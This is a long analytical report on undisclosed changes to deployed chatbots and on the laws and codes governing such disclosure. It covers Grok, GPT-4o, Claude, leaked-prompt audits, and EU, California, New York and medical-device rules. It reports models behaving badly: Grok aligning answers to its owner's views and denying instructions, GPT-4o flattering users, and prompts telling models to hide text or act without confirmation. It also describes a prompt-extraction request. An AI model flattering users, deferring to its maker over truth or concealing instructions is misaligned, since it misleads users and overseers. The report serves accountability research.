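A chatbot that searches the web can give different answers when the web changes. When Grok 4 gave its surname as "MechaHitler" in July 2025, it was repeating a meme it had found online. If someone had asked the same model before the meme existed, the search would presumably have returned something harmless.

xAI described a related but more worrying fault in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When a user asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Elon Musk had said on the topic to align itself with the company. While this lasted, a new post by Musk could have changed Grok's answer to a political question without any edit to its weights or prompt.

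xAI dealt with both faults by editing the prompt. Readers of the GitHub repository could therefore see the repair, but there was no earlier edit that would have warned them of the problem. To investigate an answer like these, they would have needed the search results that Grok received, which an app could save alongside each reply.

### Serving faults and live experiments

Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in August and September 2025 also degraded Claude's responses without any change to its prompts or model names. Anthropic found that about 30% of the people using Claude Code during the misrouting had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Their follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server, so some people were affected much more than others. The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

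Anthropic shared some of its investigation on a status page, *Model output quality* (2025), before publishing its full account on 17 September. Status pages mostly report outages, but they may be more useful than release notes for this kind of fault, because a company can post there before it knows the cause.

Companies also give different users different versions on purpose. OpenAI tested the sycophantic update to GPT-4o on a small number of users before releasing it in April 2025, so some people were presumably getting flattery from a version the company hadn't announced.

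An auditor would struggle to find such a trial. If it covered 1% of accounts, an auditor with one account would have a 99% chance of seeing only the ordinary version. With 100 accounts, the chance that at least one was in the trial would be 63%, and it would take about 300 accounts to reach 95%. The auditor would then have to distinguish the few odd accounts from random variation.

Experiments can also hide a fault from the company that runs them. While Anthropic was looking for the bug in Claude Code, two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One concerned the queuing of messages and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Staff therefore missed the bug even when testing versions meant for customers. The faults also began on different dates and affected different groups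 of users, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the version its customers have. It also plans to release changes gradually if they might make Claude Code less capable. Gradual releases should limit the damage from a bad change, but customers will more often be using different versions on the same day, so a release note with a single date would be wrong for many of them.

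### The same words with a different effect

A published prompt can also mislead because an edit may have hardly any effect, and unchanged text may work differently after a model update. Patsakis and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe documents, not how any deployed model behaves.

Anthropic measured the effect of one line when it investigated Claude Code's word limit. Its engineers removed individual lines from the prompt and reran a set of tests. They found a 3% drop in the score on one test with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In its account, Anthropic doesn't name the test or give the number of tasks. A small drop on one test among many could be chance, although finding it in two models makes that less likely.

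The company also says the limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so its effect apparently depended on the rest of the prompt. Few people reading the prompt would have expected a limit on message length to make the code worse.

An outsider would have needed a very large test to detect a drop of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%, a tester would need about 2,900 questions per version, with a separate random set for each.

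Anthropic had written the limit while adjusting Claude Code for Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, but people using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 got it too. Anthropic now tells its engineers to restrict such changes to the intended model, and has promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. The promise doesn't cover the Claude app's prompts, which are the ones in the public archive.

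The Fable 5 system card describes a more serious example, in which the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic says that updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with this and with some weaknesses in child safety, and that it is working on both in training for future models. Anthropic added the new safety instructions to make up for a model that had become less careful, but a reader who noticed them might conclude that Claude had become more careful. Once a later model has learned the behaviour in training, Anthropic could delete the instructions without making that model less safe. Developers who call Fable 5 through the API have to write their own instructions to correct the same weaknesses.

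Models don't always follow instructions that seem clear. xAI presumably added "even when asked" to Grok's rule about its identity because the first wording hadn't always worked.

Anyone with API access could test how much the effect of a line in the system prompt depends on the model by running the same questions on two pinned versions, each with and without the line. Suppose the older model asks several questions at once in 60% of its replies, and an instruction to ask only one reduces this to 10%. The newer model does it in 15% of replies without the instruction and 10% with it. The instruction's effect has shrunk from 50 percentage points to five, so deleting it would look like a relaxed rule but make little difference. Anthropic dropped a limit of this kind from the prompt for Fable 5.1, and the published texts can't show whether the deletion changed the model's behaviour.

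### What each disclosure would show

In the table, "visible" means that a careful reader of the disclosure would normally find the change. "Partly visible" means that the disclosure covers only some of the change or depends on how much the provider chooses to write. For pinned versions, "visible" means that the change should reach the developer only under a different model name.

| Route | Published system prompt | Release notes | Pinned version (API) |
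|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining under the same name | Invisible | Partly visible | Visible |
| Router | Invisible | Partly visible | Visible |
| Classifier that blocks or redirects a request | Invisible | Partly visible | Partly visible: the API gives a reason for a refusal, but no notice of a stricter classifier |
| Classifier that weakens an answer | Invisible | Invisible for Fable 5 | Invisible |
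| Changed default for effort or length | Partly visible: length instructions only | Partly visible | Partly visible: developers can set their own |
| Memory and reminders | Partly visible: Anthropic names its reminders | Partly visible: new features and defaults | Partly visible: developers know only the text they add |
| Search results | Invisible, though a later fix may appear | Invisible | Invisible, unless the developer saves the results |
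| Serving fault | Invisible | Usually invisible | Invisible |
| Experiment on some users | Invisible | Usually invisible before launch | Partly visible: new weights need a new name, but other changes don't |

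## Have these disclosures helped anyone catch a harmful change?

These disclosures have rarely helped anyone catch a harmful change. People noticed most of those that came to light in 2025 and 2026 because a chatbot gave odd answers. In the one clear case where readers of a system prompt got a harmful instruction removed, from Grok in February 2025, a user had extracted the prompt, since xAI didn't begin publishing its prompts until May. Published prompts have been more useful for explaining a change that people had already noticed.

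### The instruction about Musk and Trump

In the days after xAI released Grok 3, the model sometimes named Elon Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation. On 23 February 2025, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk "Spread Misinformation"* (Jackson, 2025) reports that a user had asked Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed when looking for sources on that subject.

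Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, replied the same day. He said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had removed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Grok 3 was so new that the line can't have been in its prompt for much more than a week.

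Walls may have gone looking because an answer seemed wrong. The prompt's text then settled in a day whether Grok was protecting its owner. Users could have argued about that for months from the answers alone, because an answer that leaves out certain sources looks much like any other cautious answer.

Babuschkin took the episode as proof that "the system is working as it should" and said he was glad that xAI kept its prompts open. He had a point, since one question was enough to get the text. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) points out that the prompt also instructed Grok never to display it. Babuschkin said this was only to stop the prompt from appearing in answers by accident. Either way, users were relying on Grok to reveal text it was instructed to withhold, and they needed xAI's confirmation to be sure the text was real.

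Walls said in a post reproduced by the Latin Times that the line came from the part of the prompt that returns search results. Anthropic leaves search instructions out of the prompts it publishes, so a similar line in Claude's search instructions would not appear in the official archive.

Seven weeks later, Grok again stopped naming Musk and Trump when The Decoder asked who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both gave the new answer, however the question was phrased, and The Decoder suspected a deliberate change. That is plausible, because a change in two models at once suggests a shared cause, such as a prompt or a search system. But this time The Decoder could not cite an instruction behind the change, and it did not report that the change was reversed.

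### Twelve changes compared

The table compares these two cases with ten others. "First sign" means what first alerted people outside the company, as far as is known.

| Change | First sign | How long it took | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025: instruction to ignore critical sources | Extracted prompt | About a week at most | xAI removed it the same day |
| Grok, April 2025: no longer names Musk and Trump | Answers | Unknown | No known reversal |
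| GPT-4o, April 2025: flattery | Answers | Less than three days | OpenAI rolled back the update |
| Grok, May 2025: "white genocide" edit | Answers | Hours | xAI reversed it within hours |
| Grok, July 2025: antisemitic posts | Answers, after press reports of a prompt edit | Hours | xAI disabled the bot |
| Grok 4, July 2025: searches for Musk's views | Searches shown to users | Days | xAI edited the prompt |
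| Claude, August 2025: serving faults | Answers | Complaints in early August, an investigation late that month | Anthropic fixed the faults |
| ChatGPT, September 2025: unannounced routing of sensitive messages | Technical data from the app | Weeks at most | OpenAI confirmed the test |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, January 2026: less reasoning time | Release note | 25 days | OpenAI had corrected the accidental part |
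| Claude Code, March–April 2026: three faults | Answers | Weeks to find every cause | Anthropic reversed or fixed all three |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026: deliberately weakened answers | System card | Hours | Anthropic made the safeguard visible |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026: deleted rules on dependency | Comparison of published prompts | A day | No known reversal, and no proof of harm |

In six of the twelve cases, people first noticed the problem in the chatbot's answers. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that Grok's outbursts about South Africa in May 2025 lasted only a few hours. ChatGPT's flattery the month before was obvious. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the chatbot applauded acute psychotic episodes in one experiment. No published prompt, release note or pinned version helped anyone notice either problem.

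An official document came first in three cases, and only one is a clear success. Researchers got Fable 5's hidden safeguard changed after reading about it in the system card, but they caught only what Anthropic had chosen to disclose. The release note on GPT-5.2 could explain some poor answers from January, but it was published too late to prevent any.

Comparing prompts can reveal changes quickly, as it did with Fable 5.1. Anthropic dated the new prompt 1 September, and Willison published a summary the next day that listed the removal of the rules against encouraging dependency. But nobody outside Anthropic has shown that the deletion made Claude worse, so it may not have been a harmful change.

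There is no clear case from these two years in which outsiders used a pinned version to expose a harmful change. The best example of comparing versions this way is still the 2023 study of GPT-4. Developers may well catch problems privately when they test a replacement model, but a company that finds a fault and stays on its old version has little reason to publish what it found.

### An early warning in July 2025

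An officially published prompt came closest to giving useful warning just before Grok's antisemitic posts. According to PolitiFact, Musk announced on Friday 4 July that xAI had improved Grok significantly and that users would notice a difference. This was in effect a very vague release note. The prompt was much more specific, because by Sunday evening xAI had added the instructions on media bias and "politically incorrect" claims that Willison later suspected of causing the posts.

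Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a 'politically incorrect' chatbot* (2025) reported the new wording of Grok's prompt by 11:26 p.m. Pacific time on Monday. xAI later said that a faulty update had gone live at about 11 p.m. that night and had run for 16 hours, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. On Tuesday morning, about seven hours before the update stopped running, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, who attributed Grok's rightward shift to the edited prompt.

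Readers found an edit and linked it to a change in the chatbot's behaviour while the worst of the episode was still going on. But they were warning about political bias, which xAI had more or less advertised, and the company disabled the bot only after it had praised Hitler. The readers may also have blamed the wrong lines, since xAI later attributed the behaviour to old instructions restored by a change elsewhere in its code.

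### Finding the cause

The New York Times made much better use of the same repository later that summer. As The Decoder explains in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through the API, using system prompts xAI had published on different dates. If the underlying model stays the same, a tester can attribute a consistent difference between two runs to the prompt.

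One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the prompt from 6 July, it said data suggested the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to more than half the questions to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder says only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, and doesn't mention that answers had moved left. Few people who read an instruction to distrust the media and be politically incorrect would have expected it to move a third of the answers to the left, and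 they would have had to run the prompt to discover this.

The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that ran without these instructions. Its answers were more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant. The test didn't fully recreate the bot on X, where Grok was also reading users' posts and may have had unpublished instructions. The analysis also came too late to prompt a quick correction. xAI restored the "politically incorrect" instruction on 15 July, after briefly removing it, and the analysis didn't appear until around the start of September.

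A published prompt can also help rule out a cause. AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, said that when someone asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it reviewed Musk's posts before replying. Grok denied having instructions to consult him, but a model's denial is weak evidence. The original Grok 4 prompt is better evidence. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of political bias that uses the prompt as its neutral baseline, reproduces the text, which has no line about looking up Musk's opinions. This fits xAI's later explanation that the model had inferred on its own that it should agree with the company.

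A line's absence from the published prompts is weaker evidence when the published record is incomplete. In August 2025, Grok's website exposed the prompts for several of its personas, including one with instructions to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. xAI had been publishing prompts for three months by then, but the persona prompts were not among those the Future of Life Institute listed in xAI's repository that November.

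Testers who can't see a chatbot's system prompt may be able to prove that the chatbot has changed without knowing why. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran the same scripted conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Fictional users revealed their politics in small talk, asked about abortion and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Another model scored the replies from 0 (most anti-abortion) to 10.

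When Grok 3 took a position, it mostly agreed with the user's politics. On a scale where 5 is neutral and higher scores are more liberal, its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still agreed with strong conservatives, averaging 0.83, but its averages for liberals were between 3.9 and 4.7. An auditor who looked only at the overall average might have missed this change, because Grok 3 scores 5.10 and Grok 4.3 scores 4.72 if refusals count as 5.

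Timoneda could make the comparison only because the February conversations had been saved. Grok 3 can no longer be queried, so nobody can rerun that half of the test. The results also can't show whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of training. A reader looking for an explanation in xAI's repository would have found prompts that were apparently many months old.

### What auditors found in 88 prompts

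Many instructions that work against users would be hard to spot from a chatbot's answers. In July 2026, Lin and colleagues looked for them in the prompts themselves, using an audit method they call AISPA (Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance). They assessed the prompts under eight headings, including honesty about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, the safe use of tools, and users' control over what the system does. They labelled relevant instructions as protective or problematic and ignored those that only define what a product is for.

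Claude Opus 4.6 made the first selection of passages. In a trial on 20 passages, pairs of the six human annotators agreed 93% of the time. The researchers counted an instruction as problematic only if all three experts agreed, because a wrong accusation could damage a product's reputation.

The researchers applied 2,420 labels to 1,818 passages, since a passage can have more than one label. Only 74 labels (3%) mark a passage as problematic, but they are spread across 34 of the 88 products, or roughly 40%. The researchers say in the abstract that they reviewed 3,249 instructions. That may be the number of candidates before screening, but they don't explain the difference.

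One prompt in the sample forbids the model to discuss emotional topics or to offer any support if the user persists. Another instructs it to ignore triggers that make no sense and not to tell the user. A user would probably take either behavior for an ordinary limitation of the software.

The 40% figure depends heavily on what the experts counted as a problem. The most common problems concerned users' control, often because a coding tool or agent had instructions to carry out its plan without asking for confirmation, which some users want. On the other hand, the experts set aside 29 passages as borderline, including an instruction to "never end or suggest ending the conversation", which others would call a clear case of working against users.

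The sample of 88 also contains fewer than 88 separate products. Its 37 general-purpose chatbots come from only 13 product lines, because the researchers counted successive versions separately. This let them track changes over time, and they found four problematic labels for Grok-1, six for Grok-2, none for Grok 4 and two for Grok 4.2. A rise like the one from Grok 4 to Grok 4.2 could alert a reader to a harmful edit, but the count treats all instructions as equally serious, so the line about Musk and Trump might have added only one label.

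The prompts came from six GitHub collections of leaked or disclosed text, run by volunteers. Maintainers told the researchers they had compared several extractions of each prompt. The researchers also looked for copies of each of the 88 prompts in the other five collections. They found at least one copy for 50 of them, but only 22 overlapped by more than 70%. Lin and colleagues point out that two genuine copies can differ if they date from different months or if only one includes the tool definitions. A close match doesn't prove that a prompt is genuine either, because one collector may have copied from another.

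The study is good evidence that auditors would find objectionable instructions if companies gave them their system prompts. It is weaker evidence of how common those instructions are in current products, because prompts that are easy to extract are more likely to be in the collections, and some may have been out of date. The audit also didn't test whether the models followed the instructions.

### Changes that leave no trace

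A list of known incidents can't show how much harm disclosure prevents. If an engineer drops a bad idea because outsiders will read the prompt, there is no incident to count. The list also leaves out harms that nobody noticed, which are probably milder or rarer than a chatbot praising Hitler. Chatbots' answers seem to be the best way to detect harmful changes partly because the table contains the kinds of harm that are obvious from answers. All twelve cases also come from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, although Google and Meta probably made harmful changes in those two years too.

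The AISPA results allow a rough check for deterrence. Anthropic, which publishes its prompts, averages 0.1 problematic labels per product. OpenAI doesn't publish the main ChatGPT prompts, but they have a similar record, with one problematic label across six versions. The number for Grok had reached zero by Grok 4, the first major model xAI released after it began publishing prompts. This fits deterrence, but the number had started falling before xAI began publishing. These comparisons are too few to show an effect, and they could not detect a company moving its awkward rules from the prompt into training.

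### Who does the reading?

Very few people check these disclosures for harmful changes. One pseudonymous user exposed the February 2025 instruction, and a few reporters tested Grok's old prompts. For Claude, the closest thing to continuous monitoring is Willison's daily tracker, which one developer runs in public using an OpenAI account with a spending limit.

Automation makes the reading less tedious, but someone still has to judge what matters. Willison's tracker uses a model to summarise changes, with instructions to pick only the most interesting ones and skip rewordings that don't alter the meaning. A harmful edit could easily look like a rewording. For Fable 5.1, the model did list the deleted rules on dependency among its five points. Willison didn't discuss them in his own commentary, which was mostly about song lyrics, cartoon characters and style. The deletion got some scrutiny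 because Breunig was interested and discussed it later.

If Willison stopped, readers could still compare the prompts in Anthropic's archive by hand. The loss would be greater if the people who extract prompts stopped, because OpenAI publishes no ChatGPT prompt that could replace theirs. Research would also suffer, since two of the six collections supplied 52 of the 88 prompts that Lin and colleagues audited, and 38 of the 88 had no copy in any of the other collections.

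Volunteers also read the prompts that interest them. Grok's prompts attract readers because Musk owns it, and Claude's attract programmers who use Claude every day. A tutoring or companion app may have more vulnerable users and nobody who regularly reads its prompts.

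## What do AI laws and codes require companies to disclose about changes?

Volunteers do much of this checking partly because companies have few legal duties to announce changes. Four sets of rules are relevant, and none requires a company to tell the public that it has edited a chatbot's system prompt. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give their prompts to a regulator. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public reports on "substantially modified" models. US federal purchasing rules let vendors show their prompts to the agencies that buy from them.

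| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | What triggers a report on a change | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but tied to the AI Act | A change that undermines the company's case for accepting the model's risks, plus a six-monthly update for top models | The EU's AI Office | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
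| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | The same | The public | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal purchasing rules | In force | Whatever the contract specifies | The agency buying the model | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model |

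### The EU Code of Practice

The Code's rules on system prompts are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led its drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In August 2025 the Code's signatories included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign the Code.

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must write a Model Report. Under Measure 7.1, the report must include the system prompt and describe the model's versions, the principles the model should follow and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. The company gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and can redact it only if national security law requires it to.

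The public may see none of this. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A company can therefore comply with Measure 7.1 without publishing its prompt. The Future of Life Institute quotes that measure on the same page as its comparison of which companies publish their prompts, which might give the mistaken impression that OpenAI and Google were breaking a commitment.

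The Code calls for "the system prompt", but a company may use several with one model. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) argues that signatories must provide the prompts for all their own products that use the model, including websites, mobile apps and the API. Otherwise the AI Office could miss a safeguard that only one product has. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt included an instruction to take a non-partisan view when a user tried to force a partisan answer, but its API prompt did not. Chan doesn't think the Code generally covers prompts written by other companies that build on the model.

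This is a sensible reading, but it is one researcher's view and the text gives it mixed support. The recital Chan relies on tells companies to consider the software around a model, but it also says the chapter is for providers of models, not AI systems. If Chan is right, Anthropic has to give the AI Office the versions of Claude's core prompt that it doesn't publish. It may have to hand over the tool descriptions too, because the Code defines a system prompt as the instructions and context a model receives "before a user interaction begins". That definition would leave out the reminders Anthropic adds partway through a conversation.

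A signatory must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined, so not every change requires an update. The examples in Measure 7.6 include further post-training, new tools and more computing power per answer, but not prompt edits. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed. Each update includes a dated changelog with reasons.

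If a company plans a change that triggers an update, it must finish the new report and risk assessment before releasing the change. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the report. The Office can allow another delay of up to 15 business days if the company first sends an interim report, which doesn't have to include the system prompt.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. According to Chan, the Commission expects non-signatories to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission was due to begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect.

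### California and New York

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, the developer's website, and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

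The law doesn't require developers to disclose the system prompt or describe what they changed. A developer can therefore publish a complete report on a retrained model without saying how its answers differ from the previous model's.

SB 53 also leaves "substantially modified" undefined. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and in it they describe how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Anthropic calls its version the Frontier Compliance Framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on model reporting. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but a company that writes a loose test runs little risk of a fine. From 2027 a state department will review several of the law's definitions each year, but "substantially modified" is not one of them.

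Compliance with SB 53 can depend heavily on a company's own wording, as the first public dispute over the law shows. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it believed it was complying, and that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its safety framework. State officials would not confirm or deny an investigation.

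Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to explain edits to its chatbot's prompt. Anthropic has welcomed the law for making existing good practices mandatory, so that companies can't quietly abandon them. The law doesn't require companies to publish system prompts, however, so Anthropic could close its archive of them without breaking it.

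New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires transparency reports with the same trigger and contents as those under SB 53. It also lets large developers set their own test for a substantial modification, though they must describe that test "in detail".

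New York gives its regulator more discretion. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It might be able to require notices of prompt changes without a new law, although a company could argue that such a rule went beyond the Act's focus on catastrophic risk. Large developers must also file a statement with the office and renew it when the details change. The statement mostly covers names, addresses and owners, so retraining a model wouldn't require a new filing.

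Neither state's law covers most companies that build apps on someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company isn't a frontier developer under New York's Act if it only uses, hosts or builds on other developers' models. The maker of a companion app built on such a model could therefore change its system prompt without having to report the change under the Act.

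### Selling to the US government

Neumann and colleagues note that some governments already require AI vendors to disclose system prompts to show they comply with the rules. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. The White House budget office followed with guidance for agencies in December 2025.

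A vendor might therefore satisfy the order without showing anyone its prompt. If it does disclose the prompt, the text goes to the agency, and the order does not require the agency to publish it. The order also has no rule on later edits, so an agency that wants notice of them should require it in the contract. Even then, the notice would cover only the product the agency bought, which may run on different instructions from the consumer app.

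### A one-line prompt edit

By 6 July 2025, the prompt for Grok's reply bot included a line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Excerpts collected by Neumann and colleagues show that xAI deleted the line on 9 July. Suppose a company added the same line to its chatbot's prompt in early 2027, and all these instruments covered the chatbot's model.

The system prompt edit would almost certainly not trigger a report in California or New York. Both laws define an AI model as a system that works out its output from the input it receives, and a system prompt is part of that input. Their rules for counting the computing power used for a model also refer to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which suggests that lawmakers had training in mind. A developer could choose to count prompt edits in its framework, but that would only give it more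 work.

The EU Code is less clear about whether companies must report every edit to a system prompt. Chan argues that the prompts a company submits must match those in use, because the Code defines a system prompt as text the model receives. On that view, adding a single line would put the report out of date. The definition is good evidence that a prompt must be current when the company submits it, but weaker evidence that the company must report every later edit, since Measure 7.6 sets a separate test for updates, which most one-line edits would not meet.

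Some system prompt edits would undermine a company's existing risk assessment, such as deleting an instruction to refuse help with biological weapons. Grok's line about political correctness falls somewhere between that and a routine change of style. The Code lists discriminatory bias among the tendencies that can create systemic risk, and mentions hateful content in its examples of risks. A company could still argue that such a line was too minor to affect its case for releasing the model, and it might well believe this until the chatbot praised Hitler, as Grok did.

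The six-monthly update wouldn't reliably reveal the edit either. The Grok line was in the prompt for only about three days, so two accurate reports six months apart could contain identical prompts. The changelog might not show the edit, because it records changes to the report, not to the prompt.

Chan suggests that the AI Office look for such gaps by asking companies whether their submitted prompts are current, requesting documents on how they prevent unauthorised changes, and comparing the submitted prompts with ones that outsiders have extracted. For that comparison, the office would rely on the same volunteers as everyone else.

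### A retrained GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update came before any of these rules applied, but it is a useful test case because it changed the model's weights. The EU Code explicitly lists further post-training as an example of a change that can require a new Model Report, but only if the change is material and undermines the company's case for accepting the risks. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it would probably have seen no reason to update the report before release.

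Once users complained, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that nothing material had changed. The Code's examples of risks include threats to public mental health, and its list of dangerous tendencies includes manipulation. But even if OpenAI had completed a new report on 24 April, the day the rollout began, the five-day limit would have let it wait until about 1 May to show the AI Office. By then, OpenAI was already withdrawing the update.

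It is unclear whether GPT-4o would count as a frontier model in California and New York. Computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the 10²⁶ threshold, but OpenAI hasn't said how much it used to train GPT-4o, and the total may well have been too low. If the model did qualify, OpenAI would have applied its own test to an update it considered subtle.

A report might not have mentioned sycophancy anyway, because it falls outside both laws' definition of catastrophic risk. They define it as a risk that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. OpenAI could have accurately reported that the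 catastrophic risk was unchanged, and users would have learned less from that than from its vague release note.

Another California law, AB 2013, might have produced a more useful disclosure. It requires developers to post documentation about their training data before releasing a substantial modification to a generative AI system. Substantial modifications include retraining that materially changes how a system performs. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies regardless of how much computing power was used to train the system. It might have required OpenAI to disclose that it was training the model on users' ratings, though perhaps only in a broad summary of its data.

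### Reports after harm

These laws and codes separately require companies to report incidents. A company may have to report a death linked to a model it hasn't changed for a year, but an unannounced change that makes millions of answers slightly worse may never cause a reportable incident.

The EU Code covers the widest range of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. Each period starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. If GPT-4o's flattery had seriously harmed a user's mental health, OpenAI would have had to report the harm even if it had judged the update too minor for a new Model Report.

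An incident report can also reveal a change that caused the harm. The first report must describe the chain of events. The final report, due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident, must analyse the root cause and the inputs involved, which would presumably include the system prompt. A recital in the Code warns that companies may lose or overwrite such information before they notice an incident. That is a good reason to keep every version of a prompt, though the Code doesn't specifically require it.

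Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" in California and will have 72 hours in New York. Both laws shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition covers only a few extreme events, such as harm from a catastrophic risk or a loss of control that injures someone. Neither Grok's antisemitic posts nor ChatGPT's flattery would have qualified on the known facts. The EU's category of serious harm includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so Grok's posts might have counted there, though the Code has no guidance on how to judge a chatbot's speech.

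The public will see little of what companies report. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only annual summaries of anonymised, combined incident information. California's summaries will begin in 2027 and New York's in 2028. A reader who noticed a suspicious edit in a published prompt probably could not tell from those summaries whether that chatbot had been involved in an incident that week.

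## How do regulated industries control software changes, and would their rules suit chatbots?

Regulators of medical devices and cars collect reports of harm and also control how a company tests and records a software change before releasing it. US bank regulators have guidance on similar controls for the statistical models banks use, though banks don't have to follow it.

### Medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a moderate-risk medical device usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The maker needs a new clearance for any later change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to its intended use.

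The FDA's 2017 guidance turns this test into a series of questions about software. A company can usually skip a new application if a change only strengthens cybersecurity or returns the device to the specification the FDA last cleared. Otherwise, the company asks whether the change adds to a risk of significant harm, needs a new safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect how well the device does its medical job. If any answer is yes, the company probably has to apply. If not, it records its reasoning and goes ahead.

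This would be slow for a device that uses machine learning, because its maker may want to retrain it often. The FDA therefore lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the FDA can authorise future modifications as part of the device's original application, and the company can then make them without applying again. The agency issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

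A plan has three parts, which Vecchione summarises in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The description of modifications lists the changes the company intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and release them, including the results they must achieve. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol deals with those risks.

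Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with such a plan. The software uses AI to guide medical staff as they take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA's rules for this type of device require a protocol that states how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It must also give the measurements, pass marks and methods for testing changes within its scope.

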